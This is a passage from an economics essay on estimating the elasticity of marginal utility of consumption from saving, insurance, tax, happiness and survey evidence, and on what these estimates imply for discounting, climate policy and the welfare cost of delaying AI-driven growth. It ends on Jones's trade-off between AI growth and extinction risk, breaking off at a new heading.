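Most estimates come from how people's saving responds to interest rates. When the interest rate rises, each dollar saved buys more consumption later, so people have a reason to consume less now and more in future. Someone with a high η is reluctant to do this, because extra consumption in a comfortable year adds little to their utility. In the standard model, a rise of one percentage point in the real interest rate increases consumption growth by 1/η percentage points, where 1/η is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution.

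Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied this model to quarterly British data from 1975 to 2011. They compared the growth of consumption per person, leaving out durable goods, with the real interest rate. Consumption grew 0.631 points faster for each extra point of interest, which gives

η = 1 / 0.631 ≈ 1.58

with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.99.

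The main weakness is that the method counts every failure to respond to interest rates as a high η, though people may fail to respond because they can't borrow, own no financial assets or don't follow interest rates. The problem is worse when the measured response is small, because η is one divided by that response. A response of 0.5 implies an η of 2, but 0.1 implies 10, and no response at all implies that η is infinite. Earlier British estimates also varied widely between periods, which Groom and Maddison find unsurprising given the oil shocks, record inflation and financial deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s.

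### Insurance and asset prices

Since η also measures risk aversion in the constant-elasticity formula, the amount of insurance people buy offers another way to estimate it. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so people who buy insurance lose money on average and must value the protection. In a model by the economist George Szpiro, people leave a share λ/η of their wealth uninsured, where λ is the markup of premiums over claims. With a markup of 50 percent, someone with an η of 2 would leave a quarter of their wealth uninsured, and someone with an η of 4 would leave an eighth.

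Groom and Maddison estimated η at 2.19 using British data on wealth and insurance claims, but they had only about ten observations. They assumed that insurance buyers know how likely they are to make a claim. They also treated all insurance as voluntary, although the law requires drivers to have it and mortgage lenders often insist on it.

Financial markets give much higher numbers. Shares tend to do badly when consumption falls, so investors demand a higher return for holding them:

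extra return ≈ risk aversion × covariance of returns with consumption growth

National consumption is very steady, so its covariance with share returns is tiny, and only very high risk aversion can explain the returns people get. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate risk aversion from reluctance to shift consumption over time. According to the 2022 working paper, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, the average estimate was 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. However, anything else that raises the return on shares, such as the fear of rare disasters in Barro's model, looks like extreme risk aversion if the model used for the estimate leaves it out.

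### Working hours and food

In 2006 Raj Chetty proposed inferring η from how people's working hours respond to pay. Take a worker whose only income is wages. If the hourly wage doubles and hours stay the same, an extra hour brings in twice as much money, but each extra dollar adds 2^(−η) times as much utility as before. At η = 1 the two effects cancel out, so the worker has no reason to change hours. At η = 2 the extra hour is worth half as much as before, so the worker would cut back. Studies of labour supply don't find that pay rises make people work drastically less. Chetty concluded that η is around 1 and could hardly be above 2.

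Chetty's argument assumes that workers can choose their hours, and it needs an adjustment if people value consumption more when they have less free time. *Publication and Identification Biases in Measuring the Intertemporal Substitution of Labor Supply* examines 723 estimates of how readily people move in and out of work as wages vary over time. The average elasticity was 0.5, but half of that came from selective publication and the other half from poorly designed comparisons, leaving roughly zero. Chetty used different elasticities, so this doesn't refute him. But if people rarely adjust their hours for any reason, steady hours as pay rises are weak evidence that η is near 1.

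Food spending provides another estimate. If the enjoyment of food doesn't depend on what else people own, η is roughly how much food purchases rise with income divided by how much they fall when food prices rise. Groom and Maddison obtained 3.57 for Britain, with a standard error of 2.19, which is too imprecise to be useful. They also cite a warning from the economists Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer that this method tends to produce values between 1 and 3 even when its main assumption is false, so a plausible result is not evidence that the method works.

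### Taxes as equal sacrifice

Tax schedules may reveal what a society believes about marginal utility. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that equal taxation should mean equal sacrifice. If governments follow his principle, everyone loses the same amount of utility by paying tax:

u(Y) − u(Y − T) = the same constant at every income Y

where T is the tax paid. With constant-elasticity utility, this leads to

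η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

An average tax rate of 20 percent and a rate of 30 percent on the next pound earned would imply an η of ln 0.7 / ln 0.8, or about 1.6. A flat tax implies an η of 1, because under log utility everyone who loses the same percentage of income loses the same utility.

Groom and Maddison applied the formula to British earnings from just above the tax allowance to £1.94 million, using data from between 2000 and 2010. They estimated η at 1.52 when they weighted each band by its number of taxpayers, and at 1.27 when they weighted all bands equally. For a person on the average production wage, the formula gives an average η of 1.45 between 1948 and 2007.

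An obvious objection to this method is that governments also consider work incentives and which groups will vote for them when they set taxes, not just equal sacrifice. The method is especially unhelpful at high incomes. Nearly all of a very large salary falls in the top tax band, so the average rate approaches the marginal rate and the formula gives an η close to 1, whatever anyone thinks about the marginal utility of income to the very rich. This probably explains why the estimate was lower when the sparsely populated top bands counted as much as the others.

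### Life satisfaction

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The marginal utility of income*, estimated η from how people's reported happiness varied with their income. They used six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The estimates were close, ranging from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. Killingsworth found that well-being rises linearly with the logarithm of income, which corresponds to an η of 1.

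The close agreement partly reflects a shared assumption that each step on the happiness scale represents the same amount of utility. Layard and colleagues tested this assumption and found only a small bias. Correcting for it lowered their estimate to 1.24, but they could check the scale only against other assumptions about how people answer. Their method avoids some of the problems with estimates based on saving and insurance, since it doesn't require people to make sensible financial decisions.

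### The value of life and income

As people get richer, they will pay more to avoid a risk of death, partly because money means less to them. The money value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, this value rises by

η + 1/v percent

where v is again the value of a life-year. The first term comes from the fall in marginal utility, and the second from the fact that a richer life is slightly better. Since 1/v is positive, η can't exceed the percentage by which the value of life rises.

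Viscusi and Masterman's synthesis estimates that percentage at about 0.6. With Jones's v of 6, η would then be only 0.43. In *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) cite the figure but leave this method out of their own synthesis. They think the method's underlying model reduces people's complicated feelings about death to a simplistic calculation about wealth.

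They may be right, but the conflict is a problem for anyone who combines a high η with estimates of the value of life. If η is 2 and v is 6, doubling someone's consumption should raise the money value of a year of their life more than fourfold, whereas an income effect of 0.6 would raise it by only about half. Jones's v of 6 comes from what people pay to reduce the risk of death, so a planner who uses it can't dismiss that evidence as worthless.

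### Questionnaires and experiments

Researchers can also ask people to choose between gambles, or between more and less equal distributions of income. The answers vary widely. In one British survey that Groom and Maddison describe, the median answers implied an η of 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality between people, and 8.8 for inequality over time. An η of 8.8 would mean that a dollar does about 450 times as much good for one person as for someone twice as rich, a figure few people would defend if they saw it written down. The participants were a convenience sample, and the framing of hypothetical questions can change the answers.

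Experiments with real money avoid hypothetical choices but must use small sums and short delays, so they are a poor guide to large changes in lifetime income. In a survey of more than 200 specialists in discounting, the mean estimate of η was 1.3 and the median was 1. Acland and Greenberg point out that even experts could hardly guess η without knowing some of the earlier studies, so their answers aren't independent evidence.

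### Selective publication

Suppose people respond only slightly to interest rates. Some studies with noisy data will by chance find a negative response, which makes no sense in the standard model. A researcher may reasonably distrust this result and try another method, or not publish at all. Another study may be just as wrong in the other direction, but its large positive response looks normal and gets published. The average published response is then too high, so the η inferred from it is too low.

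In *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havranek (2015) looked for this pattern in 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 studies. If researchers published every result, less precise estimates would fall above and below the true value equally often, and an estimate's size would be unrelated to its standard error. In the 2013 draft, *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, Havranek found that estimates rose by about two for each unit of standard error. Researchers with noisier data were reporting larger effects, typically about as large as they needed for statistical significance. He calculated that they may have discarded up to three quarters of their negative results.

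The average published elasticity was 0.5, equivalent to an η of 2. After correction, it fell to zero in studies of national data and to about 0.2 in studies of individual households. Havranek considers households that own assets the best guide, because others may have no way to respond to interest rates. For asset owners, the corrected figure is 0.3 to 0.4, which implies an η between 2.5 and 3.3. He concludes that most of the evidence is inconsistent with elasticities above 0.8, or an η below 1.25. Barro's work on disasters used an elasticity of 2, equivalent to an η of 0.5.

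The same habit has the opposite effect in research on risk. Researchers are suspicious of estimates that show people enjoying risk, but there is no obvious point at which an estimate of risk aversion becomes too high to publish. Elminejad and colleagues estimate that correcting for selective publication reduces the average estimate of risk aversion to 1 in economics and to between 2 and 7 in finance. These corrections are uncertain, and in the working paper the corrected averages range from 0.4 to 1.2 for economics and from 0.6 to 11 for finance, depending on the statistical method.

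| Evidence | Estimates | Average before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, as η (Havranek) | 2,735 | 2 | 2.5 to 3.3 for asset owners |
| Risk aversion, economics (Elminejad and colleagues) | 590 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Risk aversion, finance (Elminejad and colleagues) | 431 | 45 | 2 to 7 |

For a delay of known length, the evidence on saving is more relevant than the evidence on risk. At an η between 2.5 and 3.3, delaying a hundredfold rise in consumption by a year would lose only as much welfare as 0.4 to 0.7 years of present consumption. These figures are probably too low. Correcting for selective publication removes the exaggeration from published estimates of how much people respond to interest rates, but we still can't tell whether the weak responses that remain come from steeply falling marginal utility or from people paying little attention to interest rates. In national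 data the corrected response is zero, which would imply an infinite η that nobody believes.

### Combining the methods

Groom and Maddison combined their British estimates with one from Layard and colleagues' happiness research, six in all, and obtained an η of 1.5 or 1.6 depending on the averaging method. They could not reject the hypothesis that all six measure the same number. The simpler average weights estimates by their precision, so the tax estimate for 2000–2010 receives about 85 percent of the weight. That estimate is precise because British tax rates fit the equal-sacrifice formula closely, but that fit doesn't prove that the government was trying to equalise sacrifice. Excluding the estimate hardly changes the average but widens the confidence interval to between 1.4 and 1.8.

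Acland and Greenberg averaged 1,711 American and British estimates of η from 158 studies and got 1.61, with a confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. They checked whether this was plausible by comparing an American household on $44,250 a year with one on $128,000. At an η of 1.6, an extra dollar does about five times as much good for the poorer household. If that household divided its income evenly between the main categories of spending, it would have about two thirds of what it needed for an adequate diet, and an extra $100 a month would close half the gap. They think it reasonable that this would matter about five times as much as whatever the richer household would buy with the same $100.

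All but 20 of the 1,711 estimates come from saving, so the average mostly reflects one method. Acland and Greenberg also didn't correct for selective publication. They argue it can't be a serious problem because 14 percent of the saving estimates are negative and more than half are statistically insignificant. Their argument doesn't fully answer Havranek, who found that some negative results are published, but far fewer than chance would produce.

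Converting saving responses into values of η may also bias the average downwards. Suppose two studies find responses of 1 and 0.25, each with a standard error of 0.2. These imply η values of 1 and 4, with standard errors of 0.2 and 3.2 under the usual approximation. An average weighted by precision would give the first study 256 times the weight of the second and produce an η of 1.01. Averaging the responses before converting them would give 1.6. If Acland and Greenberg's standard errors come from this approximation, their average favours studies that happened to find a low η.

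The average η is 1.9 in studies published in the twentieth century and 1.1 in those published since, although the difference isn't statistically significant once Acland and Greenberg account for other features of the studies. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (2026), James Hammitt doubts that more data can settle the value of η. Every method requires strong assumptions, which researchers don't always recognise, and he concludes that anyone weighting gains to people with different incomes has to rely on judgement.

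A working range of 1.2 to 2 for η seems reasonable, since most methods produce values within or close to it. Values outside this range also deserve some weight, particularly those below it, because a low η has a large effect on the welfare cost of delay.

### Incomes nobody has had

All this evidence comes from people with incomes close to today's. Acland and Greenberg's formula becomes hard to judge well before incomes reach abundance. At an η of 1.6, a dollar does about 1,600 times as much good for a household on $5,000 a year as for one on $500,000, an income ratio equal to that of the hundredfold leap. They acknowledge that comparing the lives of two such households "might become quite abstract".

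In *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a report for the think tank Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Acland deals with the problem by limiting how far the weights can rise or fall. He stops adjusting them below about $14,000 a year and above about $140,000, after taxes and benefits and with an allowance for household size. He acknowledges that academics know little about the marginal utility of income outside this range. The $4 million a year that a hundredfold increase would bring the average American is nearly 30 times the upper limit.

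η itself might change along the way. Szpiro found no clear evidence that risk aversion varies with wealth, but his data covered only ordinary levels of wealth. Suppose η is 1.5 until consumption reaches ten times today's level and 0.9 after that. Utility then has no ceiling, whereas a constant η of 1.5 would limit the loss from a year's delay to two years of present consumption. But for a hundredfold leap, the loss rises only from 1.8 years to 2.2. Most of the loss in both cases comes from the first tenfold increase, which is also closer to the incomes that economists have studied. What happens at extreme incomes matters much more for a leap of a millionfold, or for growth that never ends.

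Whether utility is bounded therefore matters less than it can seem. Utility rises without limit at an η of 0.9 and has a ceiling at 1.1. No existing method can reliably tell these values apart, and the margin of error around Acland and Greenberg's average for recent studies includes both. Yet the loss from delaying a tenfold increase by a year is similar, at 2.6 years of present consumption if η is 0.9 and 2.1 years if it is 1.1. The ceiling at 1.1 is also so distant that people would have to become ten billion times richer to get 90 percent of the possible gain.

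| η | Source of the value | Loss at X = 10 | Loss at X = 100 | X without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Upper bound from the value of life | 3.8 | 13 | no limit |
| 0.9 | Within the margin of error of recent studies | 2.6 | 5.8 | no limit |
| 1.1 | Average of recent studies | 2.1 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 1.26 | Life satisfaction | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1.6 | Acland and Greenberg's full average | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
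| 2 | Top of the working range | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | Saving by asset owners, corrected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The losses are again in years of present consumption per year of delay. Within the working range of 1.2 to 2, the loss varies by a factor of two for a tenfold leap (from 1.8 to 0.9) and by a factor of three for a hundredfold leap (from 3 to 1). If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, delaying the hundredfold leap by a year is as bad as losing between two and six months of life. Across the whole table, the loss varies by a factor of about eight for the tenfold leap and 27 for the hundredfold leap. Even the largest loss, 13 years of consumption, is far below the 99 years of lost output.

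A planner who is unsure about η should average the losses across its possible values rather than use the middle of the range. If values of 1 and 2 are equally likely, the average loss from delaying a hundredfold leap by a year is 2.8 years of present consumption, compared with 1.8 years for an η of 1.5. This assumes that a year of present consumption matters equally whichever value is correct. The average is higher because lowering η increases the loss by much more than raising it by the same amount reduces the loss. A 10 percent chance that η is 0.6 contributes 1.3 years to the expected loss, which is more than the total loss if η were known to be 2.

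## Whether curvature should describe behaviour or express an ethical judgement

Estimates of η from saving, insurance, taxes and surveys differ partly because they measure different attitudes. The constant-elasticity formula uses the same number for dislike of risk, reluctance to shift consumption over time and a society's dislike of inequality between people. Even if economists could measure that number perfectly, a planner might have ethical reasons to use a different one.

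If abundance arrives a year late, mostly the same people live through the wait and enjoy the abundance afterwards, so the evidence on saving is the most relevant. If the delay lasts thirty years, many of today's adults never see abundance, while their grandchildren may have it from birth. Weighing one group against the other requires a judgement about inequality that can't be derived from data on how people save for their own retirement.

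Disliking inequality can also be a reason not to wait. Suppose that waiting would let developers raise consumption under abundance to 200 times today's level instead of 100. At η = 2, each year at the higher level adds the equivalent of 0.005 years of present consumption per person, so it takes 198 such years to make up for one year of waiting. Under log utility (η = 1), it takes fewer than seven. A planner with a high η would therefore be reluctant to make people today wait in order to increase the consumption of descendants who would already be rich.

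### The Ramsey rule

Economists who evaluate long-term projects need to know what return would justify a sacrifice today. Suppose society gives up one unit of consumption now and gets back 1 + r units next year. If consumption grows at a rate g, marginal utility next year will be (1 + g)^(−η) times today's. A planner with pure time preference also marks next year's utility down by ρ. The project just breaks even when

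(1 + r) × (1 + g)^(−η) / (1 + ρ) = 1

and for small rates this is approximately

r = ρ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, which also gives the return on saving in a steadily growing economy. Freeman (2016) explains that it began in Ramsey's 1928 paper as a condition for the best level of saving, under which the return on extra capital should equal ρ + ηg. Some economists have since chosen ρ and η on ethical grounds to calculate the r that governments ought to use. Others have started from the returns people actually earn and looked for values of ρ and η that fit.

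With ρ at 1 percent and continuous compounding, the rule gives:

| η | r at 2 percent growth | r at 10 percent growth | Value today of $100 in fifty years, at 2 percent growth | At 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 11% | $22 | 41 cents |
| 2 | 5% | 21% | $8 | 0.3 cents |
| 3 | 7% | 31% | $3 | 0.002 cents |

If growth were 10 percent a year, people fifty years from now would be almost 150 times as rich as we are, so hardly any investment would be worth making for their sake.

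The rule applies only to small changes, not to a hundredfold leap. Suppose η is 2 and the leap comes a year late. The lost output is worth 99 years of present consumption if valued at the marginal utility of people who are still waiting, but only 0.0099 years if valued at that of people who already live in abundance. The actual loss is 0.99 years, which differs from each estimate by a factor of 100. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, commissioned by the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) advise against applying a standard discount rate to "transformational" projects, which might change the economy's growth rate. They recommend analysing the welfare effects directly.

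### The dispute over climate change

Much of the damage from greenhouse gases comes decades or centuries after the emissions, so climate economists had to argue about ρ and η long before anyone applied them to AI. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a ρ of 0.1 percent and an η of 1. With consumption growing by 1.3 percent a year, r was 1.4 percent, so damage a century away kept about a quarter of its value. Stern saw no ethical reason to care less about people because they are born later, so his 0.1 percent reflected only the chance that humanity would die out before the benefits arrived.

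William Nordhaus, whose models had long recommended cutting emissions slowly at first, objected that nobody saves or invests as if r were 1.4 percent. He used a ρ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which give an r of 5.5 percent at 2 percent growth, close to the return he observed on capital. If other investments earn that much, he argued, a government that invests in projects earning 1.4 percent leaves later generations poorer than they could have been. The best reply is that market returns reflect only the choices of people now alive, weighted by their wealth. There is also no guarantee that the people harmed by climate change would receive the proceeds of the other investments.

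Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's values lead to absurd results. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would permanently cut consumption by 0.1 percent from 2200. With Stern's ρ and η, people today should give up up to 56 percent of a year's consumption to remove it. The example depends heavily on log utility, under which a loss of 0.1 percent matters as much to the very rich as to the poor. Raising η to 2, with ρ still at 0.1 percent and growth at 1.3 percent, cuts the justified payment to about half a percent of a year's consumption. The welfare loss from delaying endless growth is very large at η = 1 for the same reason.

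Partha Dasgupta agreed with Stern about ρ but thought an η of 1 showed too little concern for inequality, and preferred values between 2 and 4. His argument was ethical, and he tested it on saving. If capital earns 4 percent a year and all growth comes from saving, the best share of income to save is

(r − ρ) / (η × r) = (4 − 0.1) / (1 × 4) = 97.5 percent

Few people would accept that they ought to live on a fortieth of their income to benefit descendants who will be far richer. At η = 3, the share of income they ought to save falls to 32.5 percent, which is high but not absurd.

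Dasgupta's example is weaker if technology improves anyway, because future people then get richer without such sacrifices. In a simple model where capital earns 30 percent of income and technology raises output by 1.3 percent a year, Stern's values imply saving about 28 percent of income. That is still more than most countries save after replacing worn-out equipment, but no longer looks like a refutation of η = 1.

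Martin Weitzman took a position between Stern and Nordhaus. He thought 2 percent for ρ, 2 for η and 2 percent for growth were reasonable guesses, which give an r of 6 percent. But he doubted that anyone knows the right rate for the distant future. If 6 percent and 1.4 percent are equally likely, a planner should average the present values they produce, not the rates. A dollar a century away is worth a quarter of a cent at 6 percent and 25 cents at 1.4 percent. The average of about 12 cents corresponds to a rate of only 2.1 percent. Weitzman also thought that a small chance of catastrophe could matter more than everything else in the calculation, so he supported much of Stern's policy even though he rejected Stern's parameters.

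The most extreme version of Weitzman's argument about catastrophe assumes that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Critics replied that the result depends largely on this assumption. Economists know as little about the shape of the utility curve near zero consumption as they do about its shape at a hundred times today's income.

His averaging also applies to forecasts of abundance. Suppose growth over the next fifty years is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent, with η at 2 and ρ at 1 percent. The two possible discount rates are 5 and 21 percent, but averaging the present values gives an effective rate of 6.4 percent. Someone who is unsure whether AI will bring abundance should therefore discount ordinary investments almost as if it won't, because those investments matter most if people remain comparatively poor.

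| | ρ | η | r at 2 percent growth | Loss from delaying a hundredfold leap by a year, in years of present consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | 4.6 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| Dasgupta, middle of his range | 0.1% | 3 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Weitzman | 2% | 2 | 6% | 0.99 |

Stern and Dasgupta both gave ethical reasons, yet their values of η imply losses from delay that differ by a factor of nine. Dasgupta and Nordhaus reasoned in opposite ways but reached similar discount rates. In climate policy the discount rate matters most, and a high ρ can make up for a low η. Someone who wants a discount rate r of about 6 percent can choose an η of 1 with a ρ of 4 percent, or an η of 3 with a ρ near zero. For a leap that is coming soon, ρ barely affects the loss from a year's delay, so people who agree on the discount rate can still disagree widely about that loss.

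### What experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed discounting specialists and found a median η of 1 and a mean of 1.3, closer to Stern's value than to Dasgupta's. They asked separately about pure time preference (ρ), η, growth and interest rates to find out where the disagreement came from. The most common answer for ρ was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018).

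Experts recommended discount rates from 0 to 10 percent, with a mean of 2.27 percent in the working-paper version of the survey by Drupp and colleagues. More than three quarters nonetheless found 2 percent acceptable. Most didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule, under which their average answers for ρ and η would imply a rate of about 3.7 percent at 2 percent growth, well above the mean they recommended.

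The experts thought that ethical considerations should count for more than facts about markets and behaviour, but most wanted governments to use both. The title of a later study summarises its finding: *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Such agreement is useful to a finance ministry that needs a single discount rate, but less useful for judging a delay to abundance, where the reasons determine η.

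### What governments use

The British government openly applies the Ramsey rule in its *Green Book*, which tells officials how to assess public projects. Early in 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* still set η at 1, growth at 2 percent and pure time preference at 0.5 percent, and added 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, for a total discount rate of 3.5 percent. But the Treasury set η at 1.3 when giving more weight to benefits for poorer people. An official could therefore reduce the value of an extra pound by 50 percent if it went to a future person who was twice as rich, but by about 60 percent if it went to a living person who was twice as rich.

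Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026 that the Treasury use 1.25 for both purposes. They thought the most likely range for Britain was 1 to 1.5, and that a single value would be simpler. They also lowered expected growth to 1.5 percent and subtracted half a point for the risk of economic disasters, which makes safe savings more valuable:

0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

After comparing this figure with bond yields, foreign guidelines and a survey, they rounded it to 2 percent and added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project. They warned against treating the Ramsey rule as an exact identity. An older report for HM Treasury, *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, gives some reasons for caution. The rule leaves out what public money could earn elsewhere, and it comes from a purely utilitarian theory with a very specific formula for welfare.

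The current edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* dates from 28 October 2026 and changes the approach to discounting. The University of York (2026) reported that the government had cut the headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. We can't infer from the new rate alone that η has changed, because an η of 1 with growth at 1.5 percent, pure time preference at 0.5 percent and the old 1 percent for risk would also add up to 3 percent.

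Freeman and Groom propose a much lower rate, 1.5 percent, for projects such as pandemic preparedness that pay off when society is in trouble, because people are poorer then and each extra pound does more good. By the same reasoning, the standard rate would overstate the value of a project that pays off only if everyone becomes very rich, because its benefits would arrive when an extra pound does the least good.

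The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on assessing regulations, on 9 November 2023. The new version let agencies weight costs and benefits by income with an η of 1.4, so a dollar for someone on half the typical income could count about 2.6 times as much. OMB based its discount rates on government bond returns instead of the Ramsey rule. According to a summary hosted by the American Economic Association, the default rate was 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for the most distant effects.

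The η of 1.4 is no longer official. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 circular, and OMB reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version calls for a description of who gains and who loses but gives no η for weighting them. The Environmental Protection Agency then removed its COBRA tool's link to the guidance behind the 2 percent rate, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

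If a planner applied these official values to a hundredfold rise in consumption, the welfare loss from a year's delay would equal 4.6 years of present consumption at η = 1, 2.7 years at 1.25 and 2.1 years at 1.4. Officials chose these values for assessing roads, hospitals and pollution rules, which change incomes by a few percent at most.

### Weights that cancel curvature between countries

Some climate models apply a high η over time but remove its effect between countries. Nordhaus's regional model, for example, divides the world into regions with different incomes. A planner who simply added up everyone's utility would not only cut emissions but also move enormous sums from rich regions to poor ones, where a dollar does more good. Modellers who wanted to study climate policy without redistributing the world's income needed a way to prevent these transfers.

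They used a method that takes its name from the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi, who showed in 1960 that a competitive market behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. Negishi weights are inversely proportional to marginal utility:

weight = 1 / u′(c) = c^η

A person ten times as rich as another gets 10 times the weight at η = 1 and 100 times the weight at η = 2. Multiplying marginal utility, c^(−η), by the weight gives 1 for everybody. A dollar then counts equally in every country, so the planner has no reason to transfer money between them.

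Suppose a rich person consumes 1 and a poor person 0.1, and AI would make both a hundred times richer. At η = 2, a year's delay lowers the rich person's utility by 0.99 and the poor person's by 9.9, ten times as much. Negishi weights count the poor person's loss at a hundredth of its size, or 0.099, which is a tenth of the rich person's. An estimate that uses these weights would miss most of the loss that delay causes in poor countries.

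Modellers can defend the weights as realistic, since rich countries will not send most of their income abroad and a climate plan that relies on their doing so is useless. But a model can rule out transfers directly and still count each person's utility equally. Elizabeth Stanton, an economist who criticised the weights in 2011, argued that they build an acceptance of present inequality into models whose users may not notice it. There is also a tension in using the weights alongside a high η over time, because the modeller then counts a future person's dollar for less on the grounds that the person will be rich, but does not count a poor person's dollar for more today.

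### Whether choices between gambles measure well-being

All of this assumes that u(c) measures how well a person's life is going. Economists often infer it from how people choose between gambles, and John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for using such utilities in ethics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways behaves as if maximising the average value of some utility scale. In 1955 Harsanyi added that society's choices between gambles should be consistent in the same ways, and that society should be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

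Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society. If rational, this observer would prefer the society with the highest average utility and would see inequality between people as a gamble over whose life to live. If the argument works, dislike of risk should also determine how much a society dislikes inequality, and the evidence from insurance and share prices becomes relevant to delay.

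Amartya Sen objected that a utility scale derived from people's choices between gambles only summarises those choices. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Sen described one of Harsanyi's theorems as "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how to write down society's preferences but not that society should add up well-being. As *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) presents the objection, the theory of gambles supplies only an ordinal scale, which ranks options without measuring the distances between them. Utilitarians need those distances to compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss.

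The objection affects estimates of the welfare loss from delaying a hundredfold rise in consumption. Suppose someone would accept a certain 80 percent of their income in place of a coin toss between half of it and double. This choice fits η = 2, where utility is −1/c and has a ceiling. It equally fits a person whose well-being is ln c, with no ceiling, but who is cautious about gambling with their well-being. Because −1/c equals −e^(−ln c), this caution can lead to the same choices between all income gambles, so those choices can't show which function measures well-being. The welfare loss from a year's delay equals 0.99 years of present consumption if −1/c measures well-being, and 4.6 years if ln c does.

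Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016). Sen's objection assumes that well-being already has a precise scale, which the gamble-based scale might fail to match. Greaves argues that "well-being" never had so precise a meaning. People agree that a starving person gains more from a meal than a rich person gains from a second car, but everyday language doesn't settle whether one improvement is exactly three times as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi's scale is a reasonable way to make a vague idea exact, and it makes no sense to demand that it also match some earlier exact scale.

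If Greaves is right, researchers can't discover a hidden true value of η. But her argument doesn't make the gamble-based scale the only reasonable one. An economist could also define the size of a gain by how people trade off certain incomes at different times, or by how they rate their lives. These scales give different estimates of the loss from delay, and choosing between them would partly mean deciding what to care about.

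### Priority to the worse off

A planner can also favour poor people for a reason other than diminishing marginal utility. On the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in 1991, a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. A utilitarian gives a dollar to a poor person rather than a rich one because the poor person gains more well-being from it. A prioritarian accepts that reason but would still favour the poor person if both gained equally.

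Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973) contains a case in which the two views lead to different divisions of income. One person has a disability and gets half as much utility from any income as another person. A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between them would give the disabled person less, because the money would do that person less good. With log utility, the worse-off person would get one third of the income, even though marginal utility diminishes for both. A prioritarian would give the disabled person more than a third, and perhaps more than half.

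To add priority to the formula, the planner applies a second curve, G, to each person's utility and adds up G(u) instead of u. Let γ be the percentage by which the moral weight on a further gain falls when a person's well-being rises by one percent. The moral value of an extra dollar then falls by

η + γ/v percent

for each 1 percent rise in consumption, where v is the value of a life-year. With η and γ both at 1 and v at 6, the total is about 1.17. Priority adds little here because consumption accounts for only part of the value of being alive, so a 1 percent rise in consumption makes someone better off by only a sixth of a percent.

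The effect on the loss from delay is correspondingly modest. With γ at 1, delaying a hundredfold rise in consumption by a year loses the moral equivalent of 3.4 years of present consumption under log utility, down from 4.6. At η = 2 the loss falls only from 0.99 to 0.92, because people living in abundance would be only slightly better off than people today, so the planner has little reason to discount their gains. These figures depend on defining zero well-being as a life no better than being dead.

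A planner can easily count priority for the worse off twice. People who answer questions about fair distributions of income probably express both their beliefs about what money does for the poor and their concern for whoever has least. The British median answers of 2 to 3 for inequality may therefore already include some priority, and a planner who used them for η and then added γ would understate how much rich people's gains matter. When incomes are certain, it makes no difference whether a planner treats well-being as −1/c and adds it up, or treats it as ln c and gives strong priority to the worse off. The distinction matters when the planner compares people with different needs or weighs income against years of life.

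Many prioritarians apply their view to whole lives instead of single years, which changes whose losses from a delay matter most. A year's delay may deprive a newborn and an old person of one year of abundance each, but if the old person dies without ever seeing it, that person has had the worse life, so these prioritarians would give the old person's loss more weight.

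## How risk aversion decides the trade-off between AI growth and extinction risk

Jones asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends heavily on η. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility (η close to 1) should accept up to a 35 percent chance that everyone dies, while a planner with an η of 2 should accept less than 5 percent.

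Jones's 2023 working paper appeared in a journal the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In its first model, society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the second, it decides once whether to adopt AI at all. Both models compare using AI with not using it, so deciding whether to delay the same AI by a few years requires a further calculation.

### When to switch the AI off

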